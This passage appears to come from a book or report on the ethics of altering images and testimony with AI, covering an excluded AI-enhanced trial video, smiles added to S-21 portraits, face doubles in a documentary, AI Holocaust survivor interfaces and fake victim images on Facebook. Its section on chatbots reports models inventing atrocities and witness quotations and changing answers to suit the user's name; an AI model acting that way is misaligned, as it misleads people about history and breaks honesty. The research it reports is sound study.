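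The defence's expert, a filmmaker with no forensic training, had processed the video with Topaz Video AI, a commercial enhancement program. He did not know what videos its developers had trained it on or whether it used generative AI. Grant Fredericks, a forensic video analyst, testified for the prosecution that the program had multiplied the number of pixels by about sixteen, changed the shapes and colours of objects, and removed information that the phone had recorded.

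Fredericks's other objections were stronger than the sixteenfold increase in pixels, because enlarging the video by the same amount with bicubic interpolation would also have added fifteen new pixels for each recorded one. An examiner can recalculate every bicubic pixel from the original, but nobody outside the company could say why Topaz had drawn a particular edge.

In March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced version. Washington courts admit a new scientific technique only if the relevant experts generally accept it, and the judge held that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, not film-makers. The judge also wrote that the program "uses opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* notes that the judge also feared a long argument about the software during the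 murder trial.

The ruling limited what a defendant could show in his own defence, so it deserves more scrutiny than one excluding a prosecutor's exhibit. But Puloka lost little by it, because the original video was already in evidence and another defence expert could base his testimony on it. The jury convicted him in May 2024, and he was sentenced to life without parole. Resch found no published American decision that had admitted generative enhancement as trial evidence.

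The judge ruled on one program that nobody had tested for forensic use, so a court might still admit a tool with known error rates on similar footage. Its makers would have to show how often it invents a weapon or turns a real one into something harmless, because an average sharpness score would not measure those errors.

### The portraits from S-21

The Khmer Rouge, which ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, ran a prison called S-21 in a school in Phnom Penh. Guards photographed each prisoner, tortured many of them into false confessions, and killed nearly all of them. The Cambodian news outlet VOD reports that about 20,000 people were imprisoned there and 12 survived. The site is now the Tuol Sleng Genocide Museum, which displays the portraits.

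On 9 April 2021 Vice's Asian edition published an interview with Matt Loughrey, an Irish artist who had coloured more than 100 of these portraits. He had also changed some prisoners' expressions to smiles. He may have added a bloody handprint to the wall in one picture, according to a *Khmer Times* report cited in *Manipulated images of smiling Khmer Rouge victims prompt Cambodia to threaten Vice* (Seymour, 2021).

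Loughrey told Vice that women in the portraits smiled more often than men, and suggested that they were nervous or trying to befriend their captors. Hong Kong Free Press' *Photo restorer who added smiles to Cambodian genocide victims violated the law* (2021) points out that the Vice article did not make clear that he had added smiles, so readers would have taken the altered faces as support for his theory. VOD compared his versions with the originals, which people posted a day later. None of the women he showed smiling had smiled in the museum's photographs, and only one man had a smirk.

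Adding smiles, unlike adding colour, changed what the portraits seemed to prove about the prison. Norng Chanphal, who survived S-21 as a child, told VOD that the altered pictures could make it seem "that we were fine". The museum's director, Hang Nisay, said guards had taken the photographs under threat of torture. The culture ministry said the altered pictures harmed the victims' dignity and the truth of Cambodia's history, and threatened legal action under the country's 2005 Archives Act. A petition demanding an apology gathered more than 3,000 signatures in two days.

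Loughrey replied that he had worked with 142 Cambodian families and that 11 had asked for smiles. Nobody has confirmed these figures. If they are accurate, a family might reasonably want such a picture at home, particularly if the prison portrait is the only one that survives. But the relatives' wish would not justify presenting the altered portrait to the public as a record of how the prisoner looked.

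At least one family had not given consent. Loughrey captioned one coloured portrait "Bora" and called the man a simple farmer, but according to relatives he was Khva Leang, a teacher. His face had not been altered, so a check only for false smiles would have missed the wrong name and biography.

Vice removed the article on 11 April, saying that Loughrey had manipulated the photographs "beyond colorization". Its *Editorial Statement Regarding Photographs of Khmer Rouge Victims* (2021) apologised to the victims' families in an update on 16 April. Vice's editors also sent the culture ministry a letter of apology, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *VICE Asia removes article altered S21 photos issues apology*.

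Colouring alone is also partly invention, because red and blue shirts can appear as the same grey in a black-and-white photograph. The historian Tara Tran, writing for the American Historical Association (2021), describes a more defensible case from her own family. Only two of the family's photographs, portraits of her grandparents, survived the Khmer Rouge years and their flight to Thailand. In the 1980s her aunt Daly had a Californian photo shop colour them. Daly told the technician to make her mother's clothes blue, as she remembered them. The family also kept black-and-white copies.

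Tran thinks the main difference between the cases is consent. The choice of blue was also based on a witness's memory. Jordan Lloyd, a professional colouriser, published a code of conduct in response to the S-21 affair. He told Tran that colourisers should treat each picture as historical research, and that Loughrey had automated his work to post pictures quickly.

### Changing a picture to protect someone

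David France's documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) follows activists who help gay people escape the Russian republic of Chechnya, where the authorities have detained, tortured and killed them. France promised the people he filmed that their own mothers would not recognise them.

He first tried cartoon-like filters and drawn-on masks. In the interview *How ‘Welcome to Chechnya’ used A.I. and machine learning techniques* (befores & afters, 2021), he says that enlarging a person's nose made them easier to recognise, because it emphasised a feature their mother already knew. Masks that hid people's identities made them seem less human, which is also why he rejected the usual blurs and shadows.

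Ryan Laney, the film's visual effects supervisor, instead used machine learning to lay volunteers' faces over those of the people at risk. Most of the 22 volunteers were LGBTQ activists in New York, according to rdnewsNOW's *Using ‘face doubles,’ a new doc captures an anti-LGBTQ purge* (2020), an Associated Press report. The team filmed each volunteer from many angles and in lighting that matched the scenes. The software fitted the volunteer's features to the original person's movements, which preserved expressions such as frowns. Other people's voices replaced the originals.

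People could be identified by their belongings as well as their faces. Hogg reports in the magazine *VFX Voice* that people in the film, when shown their disguised scenes, pointed out a jacket that had been a gift and a piece of jewellery that was a family heirloom. The team changed these, and also altered some views from windows so that nobody could use them to work out a location. The people in the film had given only conditional permission, and they approved the final disguise.

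The filmmakers also make the alteration clear to viewers. A card at the start says that people fleeing for their lives "have been digitally disguised", and each altered face has a soft halo, which the team exaggerated in about the first twenty shots. One man, Maxim Lapunov, appears with his own face after he goes public at a press conference.

The main evidence that the method preserved feeling comes from a test at Dartmouth College. The Associated Press says 109 students compared disguises, while France recalls about 200 people. He says viewers felt slightly more empathy for the replaced faces than for uncovered ones. Laney suggests this was because they worried about people whose faces were exposed. The filmmakers had an interest in this result, and the test measured viewers' feelings, not the accuracy of each expression. Laney also told Hogg that visual noise in dark footage sometimes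 caused false twitches in the new faces, which the team had to correct.

Each way of protecting a witness loses something different:

| Change | What it hides | What it keeps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the face | Features and expression | The scene, clothes and voice | A tattoo, a coat or a light blur may still identify the person |
| Covering the face with a solid block | Features and expression | The scene, clothes and voice | The person may seem less human |
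| Shifting the voice's pitch | Part of the voice's character | Words, pauses and accent | Acquaintances may recognise the phrasing, and someone may reverse the change |
| Replacing the voice | The whole voice | The words | The new speaker may add or lose emotion |
| Replacing the face | Features | Most movements of the face | Viewers may forget that the face is not the speaker's |

Replacing a survivor's voice raises further questions when a museum presents the testimony as history.

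The alterations in *Welcome to Chechnya* cover far more of each frame than those in the S-21 portraits, but they do not change what the speakers said had happened to them. Viewers do have to trust the filmmakers, since outsiders cannot recognise a witness or locate a room from an altered window view. To use the interviews in court, investigators would need the originals, which France's team kept on encrypted drives that were never connected to the internet.

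### Generated pictures in place of real ones

In 2023 Amnesty International used AI-generated scenes of protest to illustrate posts about police abuses during Colombia's national strike. Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images* reports that a small line in the corner read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence".

Amnesty said it had consulted partner organisations in Colombia and concluded that showing real protesters would expose them to reprisals. USA Art News' *Amnesty International Faces Backlash From Photographers for Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Protestors* quotes its explanation that many protesters had covered their faces out of fear, and that the authorities were prosecuting some who had not. Amnesty also said it had deliberately left imperfections in the AI-generated pictures so that nobody would mistake them for photographs. Australian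 Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash* adds that the vivid colours were meant to honour the victims.

Critics replied that the pictures devalued photographers' work and could discredit people who document real abuses. Amnesty removed them. It said it wanted to reflect further on its use of AI and that the dispute had distracted from its support for the victims, according to PetaPixel's *'It Devalues Photographers'* (2023).

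Safety is a good reason to withhold a protester's face, but it does not require generating a scene. Amnesty could have shown protesters who had covered their own faces, blurred the others, or commissioned a drawing, which nobody would mistake for a photograph. A drawing would also have made it harder for officials to dismiss Amnesty's evidence as invented, because it would not have looked like discredited evidence.

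Other organisations have used AI-generated images more recently. The United Nations took down a video with AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict after *The Guardian* asked about it, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025). Arsenii Alenichev of the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp has collected hundreds of AI images used by aid agencies, and says they "replicate the visual grammar of poverty". *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025), an editorial in *The Lancet Global Health*, calls the trend "poverty porn 2.0" in its subtitle. "Poverty porn" is an older term for pictures that use poor people's suffering to raise money.

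With generated images, no real child has to pose in hunger and no survivor of rape has to appear on a poster, which is a serious advantage over some of the photographs that charities used to publish. But a generator trained on old charity pictures tends to reproduce their stereotypes, so it may create the same degrading scenes with invented children. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, objects to such pictures even when the seller labels them as AI, because the labels do not stop a market in them from growing.

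People affected by a crisis may also want to be seen. In *Safeguarding and the responsibility to bear witness*, Moysey (2026) argues that charities' rules for protecting people sometimes hold back stories those people choose to share, and soften the reality of emergencies. Moysey, who works for an agency that advises charities on fundraising, does not discuss AI, but the argument applies to it. If a woman in a camp wants her photograph published, replacing her with a generated woman does not protect her from anything she has objected to. Moysey suggests letting affected people help decide what to show and on what conditions.

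Regulators have so far relied on general principles. In October 2026 Winyard, who directs policy at Britain's Fundraising Regulator, described its guidance in *Putting public trust at the heart of AI in fundraising*. He wrote that charities should ask whether their use of AI is legal, open, honest and respectful, as well as whether it is cheaper or faster. A label can make a generated picture open and honest, but whether the picture is respectful depends partly on what the people it is meant to represent think of it.

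### Five questions to ask before altering an image

These cases suggest five questions for anyone who wants to alter a real image or replace it with a generated one:

1. What will the change add or remove?
2. Does it affect what the image is evidence of?
3. Can an ordinary viewer tell that somebody has changed it?
4. Has someone kept the original, and can people who need to check it see it?
5. Who consented, and to what use?

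| Case | Added or removed | Affects the evidence? | Can viewers tell? | Original | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretti picture | Invented detail, including in his hand | Yes | Not reliably | Public videos | None reported |
| Puloka video | Invented detail, some recorded detail lost | Yes | Yes, in court | Already in evidence | Not the dispute |
| S-21 portraits | Smiles and colour | Yes, the smiles | Not the smiles | In the museum | Disputed, and at least one family not asked |
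| *Welcome to Chechnya* | Faces, voices, clothes, some views | Identity and place, but not the account | Yes | Kept offline | Given, after review |
| Amnesty's pictures | The whole scene | They are evidence of nothing | Yes, if they notice the label | None | Partners consulted |

The second question matters most when someone presents the image as proof. In the Puloka case, the tool was named and the original video was available, but the enhanced version was still unsuitable as evidence because the software could have altered the movements that jurors had to judge. Labelling the Pretti picture would not have solved the problem either, because a viewer who read "AI-enhanced" might have concluded that AI had made the gun easier to see.

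When an image is meant to protect a person or illustrate a story, consent and disclosure matter more. The dead cannot consent, and their relatives may disagree. A family's permission to colour a portrait for their own wall does not cover publication, and a museum's permission does not show that the family agrees.

Anonymising an image to protect someone can also remove evidence. If a blur covers a soldier's face as well as a bystander's, it may hide someone a court needs to identify. Whoever makes the public version should therefore hide only the people at risk.

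### What newsroom and archive rules allow

News organisations mostly judge a change by what it adds or removes. The Associated Press does not alter elements of its photographs, video or audio, so its 2023 guidance forbids staff to add or subtract anything with generative AI (Poynter, 2023). Read literally, the rule would also forbid the face replacement in *Welcome to Chechnya*, even with a notice. Such a strict rule suits an agency that supplies pictures to many other newsrooms, where an editor may drop the notice. A film can keep its notice and give viewers time to get used to the altered faces.

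World Press Photo, which runs a major photojournalism contest, allows more processing. Its *What counts as manipulation* permits limited noise reduction and automatic adjustments of tone and colour, but bans AI enlarging tools such as Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI because they introduce new information. Since 2014 the contest has also required original camera files from photographers who reach its later rounds, according to *Why manipulation matters*. Judges can then compare the entry with what the camera recorded instead of relying on the photographer's description.

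Neither rule deals with the consent of the people in the picture. Archives pay more attention to permission, but they often mean the owner's permission. Youk Chhang, who directs the Documentation Center of Cambodia, told VOD that his archive bans any edits to its photographs. That would have prevented Loughrey from adding smiles, but it would also stop a family from using the archive's copy for the kind of colouring Tran's aunt commissioned. An archive could allow edited copies for private use on request and require any published version to carry a notice and a link to the untouched scan.

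An archive that wants to know whether the gunman at the Velin bridge wore a badge should enlarge the original frame with a published formula, record the settings, and display the result beside the original. If the sleeve is still a grey blur, the archive should say that the video does not show whether there was a badge. It can then check the recording by the woman on the opposite bank, whose phone may have captured the sleeve more clearly.

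## Presenting survivors' testimony and the memory of victims

The makers of *Welcome to Chechnya* replaced witnesses' voices to protect them, and the witnesses approved the result. Museums and archives more often change testimony for their audiences. They transcribe interviews to make them searchable, translate and shorten them, and now use AI to let visitors question digital versions of people who have died. Any of these steps can change a survivor's meaning, even if nobody intends to deceive people the way the makers of staged witness videos do.

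### From an interview to a museum screen

Suppose one of the two survivors of the shooting at the Velin bridge gives an archive a long interview in his own language. At one point he says quietly, "I did not see who gave the order. Armed men held us at the bridge all morning. My brother asked for water, and I think one of them laughed."

Transcription software can reverse the meaning of testimony by missing one word. If a man says he did not see who gave the order and the software misses the word "not", the transcript makes him an eyewitness. The word error rate, the usual measure of such software, would barely reflect this mistake. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so if this were the only mistake in an interview of 7,000 words, the rate would be about 0.014 per cent.

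Survivors' interviews are hard to transcribe. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) mentions crying, broken-off sentences and colloquial words as difficulties, and cites work from 2013 in which software had a word error rate above 40 per cent on Dutch interviews. Software has improved since then. According to *Echoes of Ideology* (2026), recent models handled background noise well in Nazi-era propaganda films, but they made mistakes with names, older words, Yiddish and the Berlin dialect, and invented text where speech was very quiet. Those films use trained actors, whereas an elderly witness may whisper, or use the dialect of a village that no longer exists, in the most important part of the interview.

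Translation can also distort testimony. The survivor's language may have a single word for any armed man in uniform. A translator who chooses "soldiers" then blames the army for a militia's crime, as the video's first caption did. Newspapers made a similar mistake in 1917 when they took the German word *Kadaver* to mean human corpses.

Even a literal translation can change a claim. Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (*From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, 2025) asked AI models whether "genocide" accurately describes the killing of Europe's Jews. Two models answered yes in English and no in German. One of them objected to the dates in the question, but the researchers also point out that German speakers use the word less often for the Holocaust because it can seem too weak. A German-speaking survivor who rejected the word for that reason could sound like a denier in a literal English translation.

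If an editor cuts a survivor's interview to forty seconds and drops "I think", an uncertain memory is presented as definite, even though every remaining word is the survivor's.

Someone presenting a survivor's recorded testimony might ask a chatbot for a summary to print beside the screen. In *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), Todd Presner's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that AI accounts of the Holocaust commonly soften the language, omit important details unpredictably and add hopeful lessons, with phrases such as "beacon of hope". The laboratory studied accounts of historical events, not summaries of single interviews, but the same faults could turn a survivor's description of a morning without water into a story about resilience.

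A museum might use software that clones a survivor's voice to speak an English translation of his testimony for foreign visitors. The cloned voice might leave out his pauses, such as a ten-second silence before he mentions his brother. It can also make the English words seem to be his own, whereas subtitles leave his real voice audible and an interpreter's voice reminds listeners that someone else chose the words. Anyone who wanted to dismiss his testimony could truthfully point out that the audio was AI-generated.

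A museum visitor might ask a survivor's image on a screen whether he has forgiven the gunmen. If the interviewer never asked the survivor that question, the reply depends on how the museum's system works.

### Answers that a survivor recorded

The best-known system, Dimensions in Testimony, dates from 2014 and belongs to the USC Shoah Foundation, which also helped create Starling Lab. *AI-mediated Holocaust survivor testimony and historical consciousness* (Leask and Nally, 2026) explains that the foundation films each survivor answering about 1,000 questions. Staff then link each answer to the different ways people might ask for it. *Tablet* magazine reports that 30 hours of interviews with a survivor named Eva produced about 30,000 pairs of questions and answers. When a visitor asks a question, software compares it with the stored ones and plays the answer that fits best.

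The survivor said every word the visitor hears, but not always in answer to the question the visitor asked. Suppose the Velin survivor had recorded such answers. A visitor asks, "Did you forgive the men who did it?" The closest stored question is "Did you know the men who did it?", so the film plays an answer that begins, "Yes, some of them." A visitor who leaves after hearing only those words will believe that he forgave some of the men.

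These systems have spread. Bunk's *Uncanny Testimony* reports that Dimensions in Testimony is in more than ten institutions on three continents, and that the Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York offers its own version with ten survivors. A British programme, Testimony 360, adds virtual reality. Survivors who take part can decide what to say and which questions to decline, but they cannot know every question the software will later match to their answers.

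More evidence exists on whether people trust these systems than on what they learn from them. *Can AI make Hitler cry?* compared four generations of Holocaust survivors' families. The first two were sceptical of AI and cared most about emotional authenticity, while the third and fourth trusted AI more. The generations that trusted it more are therefore also the least likely to have heard the stories first hand. DW's *Digital witnesses* (2026) shows a school class questioning an image of Manfred Goldberg, whom the Nazis imprisoned as a child, and exploring the Stutthof camp in virtual reality. According to the film's transcript on Dailymotion, one pupil's favourite part was using the headsets, but this does not show what the pupil learned about Stutthof.

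Some specialists object even to recorded answers. Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, a professor of digital memory at the University of Sussex, argues in the volume by Lee and colleagues that simulated conversations give people a false idea of what AI is. Presner's laboratory views Dimensions in Testimony more favourably, because people planned the interviews and trained the software that picks the answers. His distinction seems only partly right to me. A mismatched answer can still mislead people, although anyone can correct it by checking the original interview.

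### Words that a victim never said

Other systems generate new sentences using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. A developer can instruct the model to answer as a particular person, and it will reply fluently even on subjects that person never discussed.

One website offers a chatbot of Anne Frank. Her diary, which Dutch examiners authenticated after deniers called it a forgery, ends on 1 August 1944, three days before the police arrested her. She left no account of Auschwitz or Bergen-Belsen, so anything the chatbot says in her name about the camps is invented. She could not consent to the chatbot, and readers have no recording to check its answers against.

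*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) applies five conditions to AI copies of survivors: there should be a need for the person's authentic presence, consent, positive value, openness about what the system is, and steps to reduce harm. A living survivor could agree to such a copy and test it, but could not approve each sentence it produced after their death. If someone died without leaving testimony, nobody can tell whether a generated voice resembles theirs, even though generation may seem the only way to give them one.

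Britain's National Holocaust Centre and Museum interviewed 11 survivors for its Forever Project, which lets visitors "talk to" Steven Mendelsson, who has since died. The museum's director, Marc Cave, told AFP that its rule is to "treat the tech as if it were the real person". The rule shows respect for his memory, but it is a poor way to decide what to believe.

### Chatbots and the history of atrocities

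In a 2025 survey of 1,000 people in each country, 18.6 per cent of Americans and 12.7 per cent of Germans said they had used an ordinary chatbot to learn about the Holocaust (Makhortykh 2026, *The Mnemonic Paradox*).

In June 2024, UNESCO (the UN's cultural agency) and the World Jewish Congress published a warning titled *AI and the Holocaust: Rewriting History?* Hi-Network's *UNESCO warns of AI's role in distorting Holocaust history* reports that the warning's examples included events invented by ChatGPT and quotations invented by Google's Bard. Makhortykh, who studies Holocaust memory at the University of Bern, later gave AFP the example of a mass drowning of Jews that never took place.

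Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, analysed 666 answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine that Bard, Bing Chat and ChatGPT gave in English, Ukrainian and Russian in September 2023. Even the best combination of chatbot and language was accurate only about half the time. More than half of Bard's answers contained invented claims, including quotations from witnesses who never existed. ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians.

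Newer models did better on simpler questions. In November 2024 Ulloa and colleagues asked five models 36 yes-or-no questions based on deniers' claims about the Holocaust, the Holodomor (the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine), the Cambodian genocide and the genocide of the Tutsi in Rwanda. Of the 370 answers, 37 were wrong. Twenty of the wrong answers concerned Cambodia, and 18 of those were in Khmer, which makes up about 0.12 per cent of web content. One Khmer answer blamed the Vietnamese for the genocide.

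The figure of 10 per cent is rough, because such answers are hard to mark. The researchers counted one model as wrong for calling 80,000 deaths at the Majdanek camp a slight exaggeration, although a historian had estimated 78,000. Their published answer key also gives "no" as the correct answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, but the same paper notes that the tribunal in Phnom Penh found that they did. The "no" may be a misprint, but if the researchers marked answers by that key, they counted some correct ones as errors.

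Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested five medium-sized models on 500 disputed events by asking for textbook passages, speeches, museum labels and similar texts. Other AI models judged the responses. When the request was neutral, between 11 and 32 per cent of responses were at least as close to a revisionist account as to the factual one. When the request called for the revisionist version, the figure was 81 to 97 per cent. Someone who asks for a false version is not misled by it, but can use it to mislead others.

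In response to one neutral request for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, the model described a burst dam that killed hundreds, and a curator in a hurry could have printed it. The real disaster was the explosion of a nuclear waste tank.

The leading chatbots of late 2026 are more capable than any of these models and probably make fewer factual errors, but they may still adapt their answers to the user. Conspiracy Watch describes a test by specialists in which changing only the user's name produced opposite answers to the same question about Hamas's actions on 7 October 2023.

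### Real names and generated faces

In May 2025, staff at the Auschwitz Memorial, the museum at the site of the camp in Poland, noticed that Facebook pages were copying its posts about victims. One page, "90's History", kept the names, dates and biographies but replaced the photographs with AI-generated faces. PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* gives the example of Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish boy whom the Nazis deported to Auschwitz on 2 September 1942 and murdered. The page used an invented face for him even though the Memorial had posted a real photograph.

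Other posts attached false biographies to real victims' names. One showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and called her Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz. CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm*, an AFP report, found that Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, lists a girl of that name who lived in western Germany and died in the Sobibor camp. A relative searching for her could easily find the false post first.

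Some social media posts invent Holocaust victims. On 4 July 2025 a Facebook post introduced "Henek", a violinist whom guards supposedly forced to play as prisoners walked to the gas chambers. In the story, a girl whispered to him that his music was the last thing she would hear. The post drew more than 12,000 likes and 5,000 shares, and copies spread in Greek, French and Bulgarian. Keating and Gkogkou's fact-check for AFP, *AI images of Holocaust violin players circulate online*, found similar stories about violinists called Eliezer, Jakob and David Morgenstern.

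They also explained what was wrong with the picture. One violin string disappeared partway down, and a man in the background had three fingers. Henek had a full head of hair among men with shaved heads. The prisoners wore belts, which real prisoners did not have, and were half-naked, though the guards required them to be clothed. A search for Henek in the Arolsen Archives, a large collection of records on Nazi persecution, found no match.

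In reply to the story, the Memorial said that the camp orchestras did not play while people were marched to their deaths, and that they mainly played as prisoners left for work and returned. But Jacek Lachendro, a historian at the museum, told AFP that some accounts do describe the men's orchestra at Birkenau playing as newly arrived Jews went to the gas chambers, though not as a rule. A reader who remembers only that the violinist was fake may dismiss a genuine account, as some British officials did in 1942 when reports of mass murder reminded them of the corpse factory story.

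#### Who ran the pages

In August 2025 the BBC traced many of the pictures to a network of content creators in Pakistan. Meta, Facebook's owner, pays selected users whose posts attract many views. One account claimed, with screenshots, to have earned $20,000 from social media, which the BBC could not verify. Another creator, who worked in the same Facebook groups, estimated that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month and that a view from the West was worth eight times as much as one from Asia. He said he made no Holocaust pictures, and he did not know what the word meant when the BBC first asked him.

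The creators often took over or imitated established pages. "90's History" had previously used the name of the Tennessee fire marshal's office. Another page, whose administrators were now in Sri Lanka, still carried the name of The Two Pennies, an English pub that had lost its account to hackers.

Most of the pages that journalists have traced were made to earn money, but some pictures may have another motive. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation responsible for the Buchenwald memorial, points to images of well-fed prisoners that seem intended to make the camps look less terrible, according to CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop"* (2026). ("AI slop" means mass-produced, low-quality AI content.) A careless creator could also produce such a picture, so the image alone does not prove a political motive.

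### The open letter and the platforms' response

Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* reported that Meta at first told the Memorial the pictures did not break its rules. After the BBC asked about several pages, Meta removed them for spam, impersonation and trading in pages. It still held that the pictures themselves were allowed, so a page using its own name could have kept posting them.

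On 13 January 2026 about 40 German memorials, archives and museums published an open letter, which the Arolsen Archives also signed. It blamed both "content farms" that exploit the emotional force of the Holocaust and people who want to blur the roles of victim and perpetrator. The letter asked platforms to:

- work with memorials and archives to detect Holocaust misinformation;
- act against false AI content without waiting for users to report it;
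- let users report distorted history as misinformation;
- stop accounts that post it from earning money;
- label all AI-generated content, and remove it if the label is missing.

Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported the demands about labelling and money. TikTok replied that it wanted to stop paying the accounts concerned. Meta had not answered the letter by late January, but later told German television that it had deleted some accounts and that AI content was hard to detect, according to Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook* (2026).

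The pictures were still circulating that summer. *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (Possin, 2026) analysed 100 Facebook posts from June to August, mainly about the Neuengamme camp near Hamburg. Facebook had labelled 34 per cent of the posts as AI-generated, but only 16 per cent of the videos. Some 99 per cent of the posts addressed English speakers, which fits the creators' interest in Western audiences. Most told hopeful stories of rescue and solidarity. Because a researcher searched for these posts, they cannot show how common such material is, but they do show that labelling remained patchy.

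By August the creators were also posting about living people. Summers (2026), in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, describes a post about Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland. The post showed a false childhood portrait of him, without the glasses he wore, and said he had been in Auschwitz. Kraus, one of the few people in these posts still alive to correct them, replied that he had never been there and that the post also had his birthplace and year of birth wrong. His family's train had been bound for the camp, but a bombed bridge diverted it.

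### What new audiences gain and lose

Fewer survivors can visit a classroom each year, and memorials need other ways to reach people who will never visit a camp. Makhortykh thinks more responsive recordings of survivors, or chatbots with reliable sources, could help. He also sees promise in artistic work with AI, such as a Babelsberg film university's project about the Auschwitz laundry. These projects begin with research and tell viewers what they are seeing.

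"Henek" also reached thousands of people and probably moved many of them, but it misinformed them about the camp. A TikTok video with more than 74,000 likes showed prisoners with rosy cheeks and comfortable bunks, which made Auschwitz look milder than it was. The smiles that an artist added to the S-21 portraits made that prison look milder too.

There is some evidence that the fakes also damage trust in real photographs. Pawel Sawicki, a spokesman for the Auschwitz Memorial, told the BBC that people had begun to comment under the Memorial's own posts that the pictures were AI-generated. Nobody has counted these comments or established how many of the commenters would have believed a genuine photograph before. The Memorial is concerned because, in its view, photography depends on an "implicit social contract", in which viewers trust that somebody stood in a real place and recorded it. Chi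 Onwurah (2026), a British MP, shared the Memorial's statement and promised to ask the government why platforms do not take responsibility.

Relatives differ on using AI to recreate the dead. Amy Kurzweil, a graphic memoirist, held several conversations with a chatbot of the grandfather she never met, according to The Times of Israel. Shaina Brander's 100-year-old grandmother saw her own father being shot and no longer remembers his face. Camp guards took away her photographs. Brander told AFP, "You can't make an AI photo to bring that image back to her." A family can choose to recreate or alter images of its own dead, as Tara Tran's aunt did when she had her parents' portraits coloured, but the owner of a Facebook page has no right to make that choice for them.

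### What memorials and researchers propose

Jana Keck, a historian at the German Historical Institute in Washington, proposes three rules for institutions in the volume by Lee and colleagues. They should not use image generators such as Midjourney for pictures of the Holocaust. They should not generate people, or stages of a person's life, for which no record exists, unless they clearly mark the result as speculation. They should always label AI content and document how they made it, and Keck considers "with the help of AI" too vague a label. She prefers drawings based on testimony and research, such as Kurzweil's drawings of her grandfather.

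Robert Ehrenreich of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Michael Haley Goldman recall that around 2000, people who typed "Did the Holocaust really happen?" into a search engine tended to find deniers' websites. The museum had success writing pages that answered such questions and working with Google to make them easier to find. Ehrenreich and Haley Goldman suggest similar partnerships with AI companies, along with classroom trials in several countries to find out which teaching methods work. Makhortykh and colleagues want chatbots to decline questions when they lack good information. This would prevent some made-up answers, but it could leave Khmer speakers with no answer about the crimes committed in their own country, so the companies would also need to add better sources.

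Richardson-Walden would use AI mainly to sort and search large collections. An archive could search the Velin survivor's interview this way. A visitor who asked whether the survivor had forgiven the gunmen would see the passage where he came closest to the subject, with its time in the recording and the question the interviewer had actually asked. If he had never spoken about forgiveness, the archive would tell the visitor so.
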